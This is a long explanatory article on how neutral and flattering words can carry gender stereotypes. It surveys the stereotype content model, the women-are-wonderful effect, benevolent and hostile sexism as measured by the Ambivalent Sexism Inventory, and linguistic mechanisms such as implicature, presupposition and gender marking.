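# Gender stereotypes in neutral and complimentary words

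## What does it mean for a kind word to carry a stereotype?

A gender stereotype is a belief that women, or men, share some trait or role. Many stereotypes are insulting, but some are neutral or flattering. *Gender Stereotyping as a human rights violation*, a report for the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), lists both "women are weak" and "women are nurturing" as examples. In everyday language, flattering stereotypes often appear as compliments such as "caring", "pretty" or "ladylike". Social psychologists study how such words affect the people they describe, and linguists and computer scientists look for the words in text.

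Suppose a manager writes references for two people who did the same job equally well. She calls the woman "lovely and supportive" and the man "brilliant and driven". Both letters are full of praise, and a reader might rate them equally friendly. But if the reader needs someone to run a laboratory, the man's letter gives her a reason to pick him. From the woman's letter, the reader learns that the woman would be nice to have around, and may wonder what the manager left out. Linguists call an unstated message of this kind an implicature.

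The two letters match in valence, which is how positive or negative a word sounds, but differ in content, which is what a reader learns about the person from the words. People who look for bias usually look for something unpleasant, and neither letter contains anything unpleasant. According to *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), Mohammad gathered human ratings of how much warmth and competence each of more than 42,000 words and phrases suggests. With these ratings, researchers can measure content separately from valence and study what kind of praise a text contains as well as how much.

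One pair of letters proves very little about the manager. Perhaps the woman really was the most supportive person in the building, and that was the most useful thing to write about her. Anyone who studies real reference letters has to establish that the people being compared did equal work, which is given in this example.

### Liked more, respected less

When people meet a stranger, they want to know whether the stranger's intentions are good and whether the stranger can carry them out. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued that people judge whole groups in the same way. Their stereotype content model calls perceived good intentions warmth and perceived ability competence. A group can score high on one and low on the other, and they expected that many groups would. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as dislike, so a flattering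 belief about a group seemed to be evidence against prejudice.

Communal words describe care and connection, and agentic words describe drive and achievement. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men* lists "caring", "helpful", "sociable" and "tender" among the communal words, and "able", "successful", "dominant" and "independent" among the agentic ones. Communal words mostly relate to warmth and agentic words to competence, but the match is imperfect, since a dominant colleague may be bad at the job.

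To test the model, Fiske and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts to rate 23 groups on five-point scales, based on how American society sees each group rather than on their own opinions. Participants rated housewives as warm but not very competent, and the students put their warmth about 1.5 points above their competence. Businesswomen and feminists had the opposite profile, with competence exceeding warmth by 0.9 and 1.0 points respectively.

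People can like a group and still think little of its competence, because these are separate judgments. Fiske and colleagues' model also explains why liking and low regard so often go together. Across the 23 groups, perceived competence followed perceived status almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98 among the students, where 1 would be a perfect match), while groups that the raters saw as competitors for power and resources tended to be rated as cold (−0.68). A group that has little status and competes with no one is therefore liked but considered less competent, a stereotype that Fiske and colleagues call paternalistic. They argue that the two judgments support each other, since the supposed lack of competence justifies the group's position and the praise for warmth encourages its members to accept it.

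That last step is theory, because the surveys show which ratings go together but can't show that anyone gives compliments to keep people in their place. The link between competition and coldness was also weak when the researchers analyzed raters individually. Another study gives some support to the link between kind words and low rank. Its participants attributed communal traits to low-status people and agentic traits to high-status people (Conway and Vartanian, 2000, described in W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Sexism and Stereotypes*).

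The result for housewives also shouldn't be generalised to women. In a second study by Fiske and colleagues, 148 students, 111 of them women, rated "women" and "men" as general categories. Women scored high on both dimensions, with warmth 0.4 points ahead of competence. For men, competence was ahead by 1.1. When other students reported the feelings that each group evoked, the cluster of groups that included women drew admiration and very little pity. Some of this may be favouritism by raters towards their own group, as Fiske and colleagues suspected. Still, these data support the claim that people rate women higher on warmth than on competence and men the other way round, but not the stronger claim that people think women are sweet and incompetent.

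Beliefs about competence have also changed since 2002. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research reports that people in recent US samples ascribed competence to women more often than to men, and the psychologist Alice Eagly attributes the change to women's growing part in education and paid work. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eagly adds that gender stereotypes still credit men with more agency. Someone can believe that women are as clever as men and still not think of a woman first when a job calls for drive. The scale that Fiske and colleagues first used for competence mixed competence with agency, since it included "confident", "competitive" and "independent" as well as "intelligent".

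### From what women do to what women should do

Eagly and Steffen (1984) traced communal and agentic stereotypes to social roles. People see what women and men do every day and infer what they are like. A child who mostly sees women comforting the sick may conclude that women are comforting by nature, although anyone working as a nurse would have to do the same. Fiske and colleagues cite an experiment by Hoffman and Hurst (1990) in which participants came to hold beliefs resembling gender stereotypes about two invented groups, one of city workers and one of child raisers.

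A descriptive stereotype is a belief about what women and men typically do, while a prescriptive stereotype is a belief about how members of a group ought to be, with disapproval for those who differ. In *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* (2018), Koenig reports that people think women should be warm, sensitive and cooperative and should avoid seeming aggressive or arrogant, while men should be assertive and independent and should avoid weakness. People tolerate arrogance more readily in a man than in a woman, though few admire it in either.

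"She's so caring" may report something the speaker noticed, or it may express approval of a woman for behaving as women are supposed to. Such approval overlaps with what psychologists call benevolent sexism, attitudes that feel positive to the people who hold them but cast women as pure, delicate and in need of men's protection.

*Behind Closed Doors* (2026) proposes a reason why people would insist that women be caring if everyone already believes they are. People also suspect that women are less kind in private than they appear, and they demand kindness to guard against that. If this is right, the compliment and the suspicion go together, which would help explain why the demand is so strong.

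### The women-are-wonderful effect

An obvious objection is that people simply think well of women, and there is good evidence that they do. In 1989 Eagly and Antonio Mladinic surveyed 203 psychology students at Purdue University about their attitudes to women and men and their beliefs about each. Both the students' attitudes and their stereotypes were more favourable to women. In 1991 Eagly, Mladinic and Stacey Otto had 324 Purdue students evaluate women and men, describe them in their own words and report the emotions they associated with each. Attitudes and beliefs were again more favourable to women, but emotions were not. In 1994 Eagly and Mladinic named the pattern the women-are-wonderful effect. Both male and female participants showed it, and women showed it more strongly.

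These were students at one American university, but Krys and colleagues (2018) later found the same effect in many of the 44 countries where they had people judge personality from photographs. The effect was smaller in countries with more gender equality, apparently because people there judged men less negatively.

A favourable average rating of women doesn't settle whether people treat them equally, because employers and voters hire, promote and elect people for particular traits, not for their average across traits. For example, if raters gave women 5 out of 5 for kindness, 5 for consideration and 3 for decisiveness, and gave men 3, 3 and 5, women would average 4.3 and men 3.7. But an employer who wanted somebody decisive, and who went by the stereotype, would still choose a man over a woman.

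Fiske and colleagues point out that the favourable ratings of women in Eagly and Mladinic's work were mainly for communal qualities. They also suggest that people who rate "women" have homemakers in mind. This suggestion is disputed, since Rudman and Glick cite studies in which women in untraditional roles were also rated favourably.

Koenig and colleagues (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, note that the cultural stereotype of women is on the whole more positive than that of men, yet women often face discrimination at work. Theorists explain this by a mismatch between what people believe women are like and what they believe many desirable jobs require. On this account, women can lose out even if nobody holds a low opinion of them. The same logic ought to count against a man who applies to work at a nursery school, where the flattering belief about women would put him at a disadvantage.

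### Three ways for a compliment to be biased

It helps to ask what happens when the same words go to a man.

Some complimentary words are biased in themselves. "Ladylike" means behaving as a lady should, so a prescriptive stereotype is part of its definition, whatever the speaker intends. "Virtuous", as a traditional compliment to women in China, seems to work similarly. In the experiments in *The Attitude of Work-Oriented and Family-Oriented Chinese Women*, women who put work first liked this praise less than women who put family first did, apparently because it brought the duties of the family role to mind.

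"Gorgeous" is different because the dictionary doesn't reserve it for women, so the bias lies in who receives the word. An office newsletter might include "Anna, our gorgeous new accountant," but "Kevin, our gorgeous new accountant" reads as a joke. A textbook from W. W. Norton describes a similar case in which a man remarks on a female employee's looks. He might be paying her a compliment, and he might also be helping to create a workplace that notices women, but not men, for their appearance. His remark sounds the same in both situations, so an observer would have to know what he says to the men.

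A stereotype in a word like "helpful" shows only in the pattern of its use. Neither "Kevin is helpful" nor "Anna is helpful" is biased on its own. But suppose a head of department has written references for 100 women and 100 men with similar records. She called 70 of the women and 35 of the men helpful, and 35 of the women and 70 of the men original. (The figures are invented.) Each letter may be sincere and even accurate as far as it goes, but together they present the women as assistants and the men as thinkers. This is evidence of a stereotype only if the records really were similar. If the women mostly worked on the help desk, the difference may simply reflect their jobs.

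Many compliments carry no stereotype. "She found the fault in the billing code that three of us had missed" praises a particular achievement and would suit anyone who had done the same. In-Mind's *Just a compliment*, an article on positive stereotypes, attributes the problem to compliments for qualities that match the stereotype, and recommends praising women's competence as well as their warmth. That advice is sensible, but it shouldn't make all praise for kindness suspect. "Thank you for staying with my father until the ambulance came" is entirely about warmth, and it is hard to find a stereotype in it.

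A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage word by word. It can bias far more writing than the head of department's two hundred letters, because huge numbers of people now use the same few models to draft their letters, advertisements and messages. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested persuasive writing by these models and found more communal language in text addressed to women and more agentic language in text addressed to men.

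## What is benevolent sexism, and how is it measured?

Before Susan Fiske worked on the stereotype content model, she and the psychologist Peter Glick tried to explain how men could be fond of women and still keep them in a lower position. In *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, Glick and Fiske (1996) argued that sexism has two parts. Hostile sexism consists of openly negative attitudes toward women, especially those seen as seeking power over men. Benevolent sexism is admiring and protective. The word "benevolent" describes how the attitude feels to the person who holds it, not whether it benefits women.

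### Power and dependence

The theory begins with two observations. In most societies men hold more power than women, earning more and filling most of the top positions in business and government. But men also depend on women for children, housework, sex and intimacy. Few other dominant groups marry and raise families with the people they dominate.

Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*, explain how men's power over women and their dependence on women each produce an attitude. Groups with power tend to develop beliefs that justify it, so men's power leads to hostility towards women who challenge it, such as feminists and women with high-status careers. Men's dependence on women leads to affection. A man who relies on his wife to run the home and comfort him has good reason to think that women are wonderful at these things. His affection may be sincere,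 but it comes with the assumption that he is the one who provides and decides.

Glick and colleagues suggest that people can hold both hostile and benevolent attitudes by directing them at different women. They cite an earlier study in which sexist people were hostile to career women and affectionate towards homemakers. For example, a manager could adore his wife and resent the woman competing for his job without noticing a conflict.

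Glick and colleagues also claim that the two attitudes work together to keep women in a lower position, with hostility as a punishment for leaving traditional roles and affection as a reward for staying in them. Affection also makes the hostility easier to excuse, because a man who sees himself as a protector of women can believe he is hostile only to those who deserve it. This claim about effects on society is much harder to test than the claim that the two attitudes exist.

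Glick and Fiske trace both attitudes to paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality. *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (Glick and Fiske, 1997) describes a hostile and a benevolent form of each. The names in the table follow *Gender and Sexual Orientation Differences in Sexist Attitudes Among Korean Adults* (Lee and Lee, 2026), and the phrases are invented.

| Source | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
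|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Dominative paternalism: men should control women. "She ought to let her husband decide." | Protective paternalism: men should protect women and provide for them. "You shouldn't have to worry about money." |
| Gender differentiation | Competitive differentiation: men are better suited to the roles that carry status. "Women can't take the pressure." | Complementary differentiation: women have fine qualities that men lack, which suit them to other roles. "Women are so much better with people." |
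| Heterosexuality | Heterosexual hostility: women use sex to control men. "She flirted her way into that job." | Heterosexual intimacy: a man needs a woman's love to be complete. "She's my better half." |

People say most of the phrases in the last column lovingly, and often don't mean anything about women in general. A man might tell his sick brother not to worry about money, and a husband who calls his wife his better half may simply admire her. The theory is about beliefs about women as a group, so Glick and Fiske wrote a questionnaire to ask people about those beliefs directly.

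### The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory

The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI) has 22 statements in mixed order, 11 measuring hostile sexism and 11 measuring benevolent sexism. Respondents rate each one from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), with no neutral option.

The hostile statements include "Women are too easily offended" and "Women exaggerate problems they have at work." None says outright that women are inferior. Glick and Fiske tried such statements, but Americans rejected them so firmly that they were no use for distinguishing between respondents. As a result, the hostile scale mostly measures resentment of women who seek power or complain of unfair treatment.

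Among the benevolent statements, "Women should be cherished and protected by men" expresses protective paternalism, and "Every man ought to have a woman whom he adores" expresses heterosexual intimacy. The statements on complementary differentiation come closest to ordinary compliments. One is "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess," and others credit women with a better moral sense and better taste than men.

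In the original version, six statements are reversed, so that agreement means less sexism. EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)*, a page in an online collection of survey measures, lists one as "Men are complete without women." Reversed statements help identify respondents who agree with everything. Researchers score these statements by subtracting each answer from 5.

Suppose a man called Daniel fills in the original version. He disagrees somewhat that men are complete without women, which is a 1, and the researcher reverses it by recording 5 − 1 = 4. After the reversals, his answers to the benevolent items are six 4s, three 3s and two 2s. They add up to 37, and dividing by 11 gives a benevolent score of 3.4. His answers to the hostile items are eight 1s and three 2s, which add up to 14 and give a hostile score of 1.3. Daniel rejects hostile sexism and accepts a good deal of benevolent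 sexism.

Researchers sometimes average all 22 answers, which gives Daniel a score of 2.3. A man who scored 2.3 on both scales would have the same average, although he is more resentful of women than Daniel and less inclined to idealise them. The two separate scores are therefore more informative than the average. The instructions set no threshold above which a person counts as sexist, so researchers mainly use the scores to compare people or groups.

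### Do the two attitudes go together?

Glick and Fiske tested the ASI in six studies with 2,250 respondents. Hostile sexism correlated moderately to strongly with older measures of blatant sexism. Benevolent sexism had little or no relation to those measures once the researchers controlled for hostile sexism, so it captured something the older measures had missed. People with higher hostile scores held more negative stereotypes of women. Higher benevolent scores went with more positive stereotypes, but in these first studies only among men who were not students.

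People who scored higher on one scale also tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 in American samples, even though a man who idealizes women might be expected to resent them less. A correlation of this size leaves many exceptions, and Daniel would be one.

To find out whether the pattern was specific to the United States, Glick and colleagues gave the ASI to more than 15,000 people in 19 countries. In 16 of them, the structure predicted by the theory fitted the answers better than any alternative the team tried. That structure has a hostile scale and a benevolent scale with three parts, which cover protection, difference and intimacy. The hostile scale did not divide into three parts in the American data, even though hostility has the same three sources in the theory. Lee and Lee did find all six parts among 819 Korean adults, but with a different questionnaire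 written for Korea.

In 12 of the countries, participants also listed up to ten traits they associated with women and rated each from −3 (extremely negative) to 3 (extremely positive). The traits included "tender", "warm" and "sweet", but also "jealous", "sly" and "selfish". After the team allowed for the overlap between the scales, people with higher benevolent scores gave more positive traits and people with higher hostile scores gave more negative ones. This is good evidence that the scales measure different attitudes, because respondents chose the words themselves.

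The correlation between the two scales was weaker outside the United States. It averaged 0.37 among women and 0.23 among men, and it was slightly negative among men in Botswana. It averaged only 0.07 among people with high hostile scores, compared with 0.26 among people with low ones. Glick and colleagues concluded that many sexist people are mostly hostile or mostly benevolent. Part of the overall correlation comes from egalitarians, who reject both kinds of statement. "Ambivalent sexism" therefore describes a society's attitudes better than it describes those of a typical sexist person.

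Across countries, men's average hostile and benevolent scores were very strongly correlated (0.89), and so were women's. Some of this correlation may come from a tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The team left the reversed statements out of the analysis because they had translated badly, so agreeing with any remaining statement raised a score. In a country where people tend to agree, both averages would go up. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a habit of agreeing wouldn't make one scale predict flattering words and the other insulting ones.

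### Newer and larger studies

Magdalena Zawisza and colleagues have since repeated the study with 29,518 people in 62 countries. According to Anglia Ruskin University's *Study reveals gender equality benefits everyone*, men generally scored higher than women on both scales. Countries with higher benevolent sexism scores had fewer women in paid work, a larger gap between women's and men's housework, and more acceptance of partner violence against women. Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony* reports that sexism has fallen by only 0.47 points on the 0-to-5 scale since 2000.

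The most comprehensive evidence comes from *The global decline in sexism* (2025), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. It covers 1,097 samples from 81 countries, collected between 1996 and 2023. Endorsement of sexism generally declined a little over those years, and people with higher hostile sexism scores consistently also had higher benevolent sexism scores.

The size of the decline varies widely by country. *Supplementary Materials for The Global Decline in Sexism* gives estimates for 29 countries with enough data. Women's benevolent sexism scores fell by about 0.07 points a year in Spain and about 0.01 in the United States. At those rates, a one-point drop would take 15 years in Spain and about 90 in the United States. Without Spain, the worldwide decline in women's benevolent sexism was no longer statistically significant, but the declines in men's scores and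 in women's hostile sexism remained significant. The United States supplied 39% of the samples, and many countries supplied only one.

In the meta-analysis, countries where men endorsed benevolent sexism more had less inequality on a United Nations index. This doesn't fit the theory, because if benevolent sexism helps to keep women in a lower position, those countries should be less equal. The correlations in the 2000 study were in the expected direction but too weak to be conclusive. Men's hostile sexism was linked to greater inequality in the meta-analysis, and both links had weakened in recent years.

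These findings are hard to reconcile with those from the 62 countries. The two teams used different data and measures of inequality. Most of the samples in the meta-analysis also came from countries that are more equal than the world average, so its results are inconclusive for very unequal countries. For now, the evidence that hostile and benevolent sexism occur together is much stronger than the evidence that benevolent sexism is linked to inequality.

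### What each scale predicts

In *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (2023), Orly Bareket and Susan Fiske reviewed 654 articles that used the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI). They concluded that hostile sexism protects men's power, while benevolent sexism, which they describe as a chivalrous view of women, guards traditional gender roles.

In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bareket and Fiske link hostile sexism to violence against women, passing women over for promotion and bias against female politicians. They link benevolent sexism to the expectation that women will look after the home while men earn the money and make the big decisions. At work, it can mean giving a woman simpler or safer tasks, or more help than she needs. In relationships, women may accept a partner's restrictions on their clothes or friendships as a form of care.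 Bareket and Fiske also say that benevolent sexism affects how women see themselves. This claim rests partly on experiments in which women hear or read benevolently sexist remarks.

This helps classify compliments that are hard to judge. A manager who praises a woman's warmth and then gives her the easy client may feel no hostility towards her, so he could score low on a measure of hostility. But a scale "predicts" a behaviour or belief only in the sense that people with higher scores are more likely to show it. Someone with a high benevolent score won't necessarily treat a particular woman badly, and if they do, the attitude may not be the cause.

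Bareket and Fiske also report that few researchers have tried to reduce these attitudes, and that hostile sexism may be easier to change than benevolent sexism.

### Men as providers and protectors

Benevolent beliefs about women also imply beliefs about men, because if women need protection, someone has to protect them. For example, the ASI includes the statement that men should be willing to sacrifice their own well-being to provide for the women in their lives, which is as much a demand on men as a kindness to women.

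*The ambivalence toward men inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1999) introduced a companion questionnaire to the ASI, with 20 statements and two scales, Hostility toward Men and Benevolence toward Men. Glick and Fiske tested it in three studies, two of them with undergraduates, and most participants were white. People's scores were strongly related to their ASI scores. Unlike two older questionnaires about men, it measured flattering and unflattering beliefs separately.

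EMERGE lists the statements in shortened form. The benevolent scale includes statements that men are more willing to take risks, less likely to fall apart in emergencies and useful mainly for the financial security they provide. Another is that a woman should look after a man at home because he couldn't manage by himself. The hostile scale includes "Most men are really like children" and "Men act like babies when they are sick", along with complaints that men dominate conversations and will always fight for control.

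The flattering beliefs about men concern courage and composure, which are useful in a leader, while those about women in the ASI concern purity, morality and taste, which seldom help anyone get promoted. Even someone who complains that men always want control assumes that men are powerful. But praise for men has drawbacks too. A man who loses his job or panics in a fire fails at something he has heard men are naturally good at, and this scale includes no praise for a man who would rather stay at home with his children.

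### Objections and replies

Many women agree with the benevolent statements about women, so it seems odd to call those beliefs sexist. In 13 of the 19 countries in the 2000 study, women scored at least as high as men on benevolent sexism. They scored higher in Cuba, Botswana, Nigeria and South Africa.

Glick and colleagues reply that accepting benevolent sexism can be a form of self-defence. Where many men are hostile, a woman has more to gain from a man's protection and more to lose by refusing it. Psychologists call this the protection racket, because men are the source of both the threat and the protection. Consistent with this explanation, in countries where men had higher hostile sexism scores, women accepted benevolent sexism more relative to men and rejected hostile sexism more firmly, so they weren't simply adopting men's beliefs. Zawisza and colleagues found a similar pattern for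 benevolent sexism across 62 countries.

The meta-analysis also gave some support to this explanation, since women scored higher than men on benevolent sexism in seven of the ten countries with the most hostile sexism. But the estimates were too uncertain for the researchers to draw a conclusion. Women in these countries may also simply believe the statements, as many of the men do. The explanation can't be tested directly with national averages, because researchers would have to show that a woman's own fear of hostile men makes her more inclined to accept benevolent sexism.

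Another difficulty is that the ASI records only what people are willing to tick. In Spain, one group of 216 female psychology students filled in the questionnaire in a class where they had spent a week on a gender seminar. Their average hostile score was 1.09, more than half a point below that of women in any other country. Glick and colleagues left them out of the comparisons because the students had probably guessed the questionnaire's purpose. Their answers can't show whether the seminar had changed their minds or taught them which answers look bad.

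This problem is probably smaller for benevolent sexism, since people who see nothing wrong with cherishing women have no reason to hide it. But a questionnaire still doesn't measure behaviour. In *Resistance or Cooperation?* (2025), researchers described the evidence for the theory's principles as inconsistent and mainly based on self-report, and observed how couples behave with each other instead.

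Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence of cause. Sexist beliefs may hold women back, or people may come to believe that women belong at home because they see so many of them there. Poverty or war could produce both the beliefs and the inequality. Glick and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also had only 19 countries, and only the Dutch sample was close to representative. They reply that such rough data should make a real link harder to find, so finding one is notable. That is a fair answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't show whether sexist beliefs cause inequality or result from it. To find out, researchers need to follow the same countries over time, as *The global decline in sexism* recommends.

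Finally, some of the benevolent statements may measure something other than sexism, such as religious tradition. Mikołajczak and Pietrzak (2014), in *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion*, surveyed 180 passengers on long-distance trains in Poland, 159 of them Catholic. More religious passengers tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, and conservative values connected the two. Religious passengers cared more about tradition, conformity and security, and passengers who cared more about these values agreed more with the benevolent statements. Other researchers have linked religiosity to benevolent sexism among Spanish adults, Turkish students and Israeli Jews. In Spain, religiosity had no link to hostile sexism. A devout person who honours mothers and feels no hostility towards women could therefore get a high benevolent sexism score.

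Mikołajczak and Pietrzak think the belief can still do harm. They argue that a religion that praises women as mothers favours women who fit that role, so the praise helps keep gender roles unequal even if nobody intends it. This is a reasonable reply, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine its effects. But it concerns the belief's effects on society, and doesn't justify assuming that a religious person with a high score looks down on women.

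The statements about romance raise a similar doubt. One says that people are not truly happy without a romantic partner of the other sex, which applies equally to women and men. Someone could agree with it because of their own happy marriage. It is also less relevant to gay and lesbian respondents, and in Lee and Lee's study heterosexual people scored higher on sexism overall than other people of the same gender.

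In the 19 countries, agreement with the romantic statements correlated with hostile sexism at 0.20 among men and 0.26 among women. For the statements about women's purity and taste, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.28. The romantic statements seem to measure something besides a taste for romance, since that alone should have nothing to do with resentment of women. But the correlations are so low that many people who agreed with the romantic statements must have had little hostility towards women.

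## How can a compliment say more than its words mean?

The statements in the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory are blunt, and few people say outright that women have a purity men lack. A manager who calls an engineer "a delight to have around" has made no claim about women. If listeners still infer something about women, or form a low opinion of the engineer, they must be drawing on something other than the sentence's literal meaning. Linguists and philosophers have described several ways this happens.

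### What a reference leaves out

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) argues that conversation is normally cooperative. People expect each other to give as much information as the occasion requires, to have evidence for it, to stay relevant and to be clear. When a speaker seems to break one of these rules, listeners look for a belief, called the implicature, that would make the remark cooperative.

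Grice's example is a teacher's letter about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The teacher can't be refusing to cooperate, since he didn't have to write at all. He must know more, because the man is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants to hear about philosophy. So he must be reluctant to write what he thinks, which is that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

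Suppose a company wants a senior engineer, and Maria's old manager sends a single sentence: "Maria is a delight to have around." The manager supervised her for years, knows what the company needs to find out, and could easily have praised her engineering. The reader therefore concludes that the manager had no such praise to give. If a friend with a spare room had asked what Maria was like, the same sentence would have been a complete answer and implied nothing unkind.

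Nothing in this reasoning depends on Maria being a woman, and the same letter would ruin a man's application. Gender matters earlier, when the manager decides what to mention. If she tends to think first of warmth when she describes a woman and of work when she describes a man, her references for women will more often say too little about their work, even though she doesn't mean to warn anybody. On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if he intends the listener to think it, or is at least willing to let him, so a manager who forgot to mention Maria's work has implicated nothing. But the reader can't tell whether she left it out on purpose, and Maria may lose the job either way.

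The reader may also settle on the wrong explanation. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The missing detail suggests that the speaker doesn't know the town. Perhaps Maria's manager also knew little about the technical side of her job. Grice accepted that several explanations often fit, which leaves the implicature indefinite.

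Grice's reasoning also produces too many implicatures, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* calls overgeneration. People who hear "Some athletes smoke" usually gather that not all athletes do, because the speaker could have said "all" and didn't. But the speaker could also have said "several", and nobody takes the sentence to mean that fewer than several athletes smoke. A reference likewise omits nearly everything about a person, so readers need to know beforehand which omissions are meaningful. In Maria's case, omitting engineering clearly is, though omitting her leadership might not be.

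Grice also noticed that an implicature of this kind usually survives rewording, because it depends more on the information given than on the words chosen. Changing "a delight to have around" to "a pleasure to work with" wouldn't help Maria, but adding a sentence about the bridge she designed would.

### "Smart for a girl"

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals," which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. That assumption remains if the speaker denies the sentence ("China hasn't stopped") or turns it into a question ("Has China stopped?"). Linguists test for presuppositions this way, but they try several constructions because no single one is reliable.

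"Anna is smart for a girl" seems to presuppose that girls have their own standard of smartness, because someone who replies "No, she isn't smart for a girl" or asks "Is she smart for a girl?" still accepts that standard. Listeners will also assume the standard is low, because otherwise the speaker had no reason to mention it. This assumption looks more like an implicature, since a phrase with "for" can equally set a high standard, as in "slow for a sprinter". "Tall for a woman" offends hardly anyone, because women are in fact shorter than men on average. The insult in "smart for a girl" comes from the belief that girls are less intelligent, which is awkward to challenge because the speaker conveys it without stating it.

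Compliments often rely on a standard that the speaker leaves unstated. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Monica Biernat points out that Michelle Obama, at 5'11", strikes people as very tall, while Barack Obama, at 6'1", is just tall, because people compare her with women and him with men. Biernat argues that stereotypes shift the standard for other qualities in the same way, so "great leader" suggests less leadership when it describes a woman. In one of her studies, participants called a female applicant for chief of staff more competent than an otherwise identical male applicant, but judged her less skilled.

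The same compliment can imply less about a man than about a woman. Biernat and Danaher (2011), in *Interpreting and reacting to feedback in stereotype-relevant performance domains*, cite a study in which people assumed that a man described as a good parent did less child care than a woman described in the same words. They also cite a study of recommendation letters in which readers inferred lower achievement from a favourable letter about a woman than from one about a man, particularly when they knew the writer was sexist.

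Biernat and Danaher tested whether people apply such a discount to remarks about themselves. They had 26 women and 20 men, all White students at the University of Kansas, write an email as the president of a student group. Everyone received the same lukewarm reply, which called their leadership skills "not good (but not super bad either)". Women and men found it equally negative. But when they guessed the grade and prize money the evaluator would have given them, the women averaged 1.96 on a five-point scale and the men 2.58. Women also thought the evaluator had held them to a lower standard.

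This study was small, and because it tested mild criticism, it can't show that women discount praise in the same way. It had no comparison group without feedback, so the women may have expected lower marks from the start. Answers to the two questions about standards also agreed poorly. Still, the result fits the idea that people interpret vague words with their own group in mind.

Even a statement of equality can make one group the standard. In *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, Chestnut and Markman (2018) note that "Zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "Horses are like zebras" because people put the more typical animal second, as the point of reference. "Girls are as good as boys at math" puts boys in that position. To test whether readers notice, Chestnut and Markman gave American adults a summary of research that had found no gender gap in the math scores of about seven million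 students, varying only the wording of the comparison. They then asked some participants which gender was naturally more skilled and others which had to work harder. Another group answered without reading the summary. Each of the five groups had 128 people.

| Wording of the summary | Participants who credited boys with more natural ability or less need for effort |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
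| Girls do as well as boys | 71% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% |

The well-meant sentence "girls do as well as boys" did not weaken the stereotype, and swapping "girls" and "boys" reversed participants' answers. But participants had to choose between girls and boys, so anyone who had accepted the evidence and saw no difference had to guess. The wording may have influenced that guess without changing any belief.

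When Chestnut and Markman asked directly about such sentences, other participants judged them to be unbiased. Doherty, Flusberg and Holmes repeated and extended the work in *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better*, and found that most people recognised that the wording had influenced their answers. The effect appeared only among people who didn't recognise this, while the rest tended to lean the other way, perhaps because they were resisting the wording.

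### "Lady doctor"

Linguists call a form marked when it has an addition showing that the case is unusual. A speaker who praises "a wonderful lady doctor" treats "doctor" as male unless otherwise stated. Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (*Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, 2020) give the example "female lawyer", along with "career woman" and "working mother", which have no popular equivalents for men. Word endings can also mark a form. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, 2016) mention "actress", where the plain form "actor" refers to men by default.

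People also specify a man's gender where men are the exception. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". A program that only counted which words occur together would therefore classify nursing as a man's job.

Leavy and colleagues looked for gender marking in 16,426 volumes of nineteenth-century British fiction and in ten years of articles from the *Guardian*. In the novels, "female" was 2.5 times as frequent as "male", and writers attached "female" to 28 different words for occupations but "male" to only three. In the *Guardian*, "female" made up 56% of uses of the two words in 2009 and 60% in 2018. Leavy and colleagues suggest that the share rose because the newspaper was reporting more on equality at work, which is hard to do without phrases like "female directors". The rise is therefore poor evidence that the newspaper had grown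 more sexist. They propose counting the occupations that writers mark equally often for both sexes, since neither sex is then the default.

"Lady" marks gender politely, but the linguist Robin Lakoff thought the politeness made the marking worse. In *Language and Woman's Place* (1975), she argued that "lady" often trivialises the woman it refers to. She gave the example of a newspaper calling the campaigner Madalyn Murray O'Hair a "lady atheist", which made her sound like an eccentric. Lakoff also listed adjectives she associated with women's own speech, such as "adorable", "charming", "sweet", "lovely" and "divine". A woman could call any idea terrific, she wrote, but "What a divine idea!" would suit only an idea of no great importance.

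Lakoff drew mostly on her own intuitions and the speech of people she knew, and later researchers criticised her for this. In 1980 William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins published a study of witnesses in North Carolina courtrooms. They found that the features Lakoff had called women's language depended more on a witness's social standing and experience of court than on sex. This counts against her account of how women talk but mostly doesn't affect her point about "lady". The word has surely changed since 1975, though, and in some places it is still the ordinary polite word for a woman.

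In the same year as Lakoff's book, Muriel Schulz argued in *The Semantic Derogation of Woman* that words for women tend to acquire negative meanings over time, often ending as sexual insults. "Hussy" once meant a housewife. "Mistress" and "courtesan" began as counterparts of "master" and "courtier", which are still respectable words. If Schulz is right, a word for a woman that is polite today may not stay polite for long.

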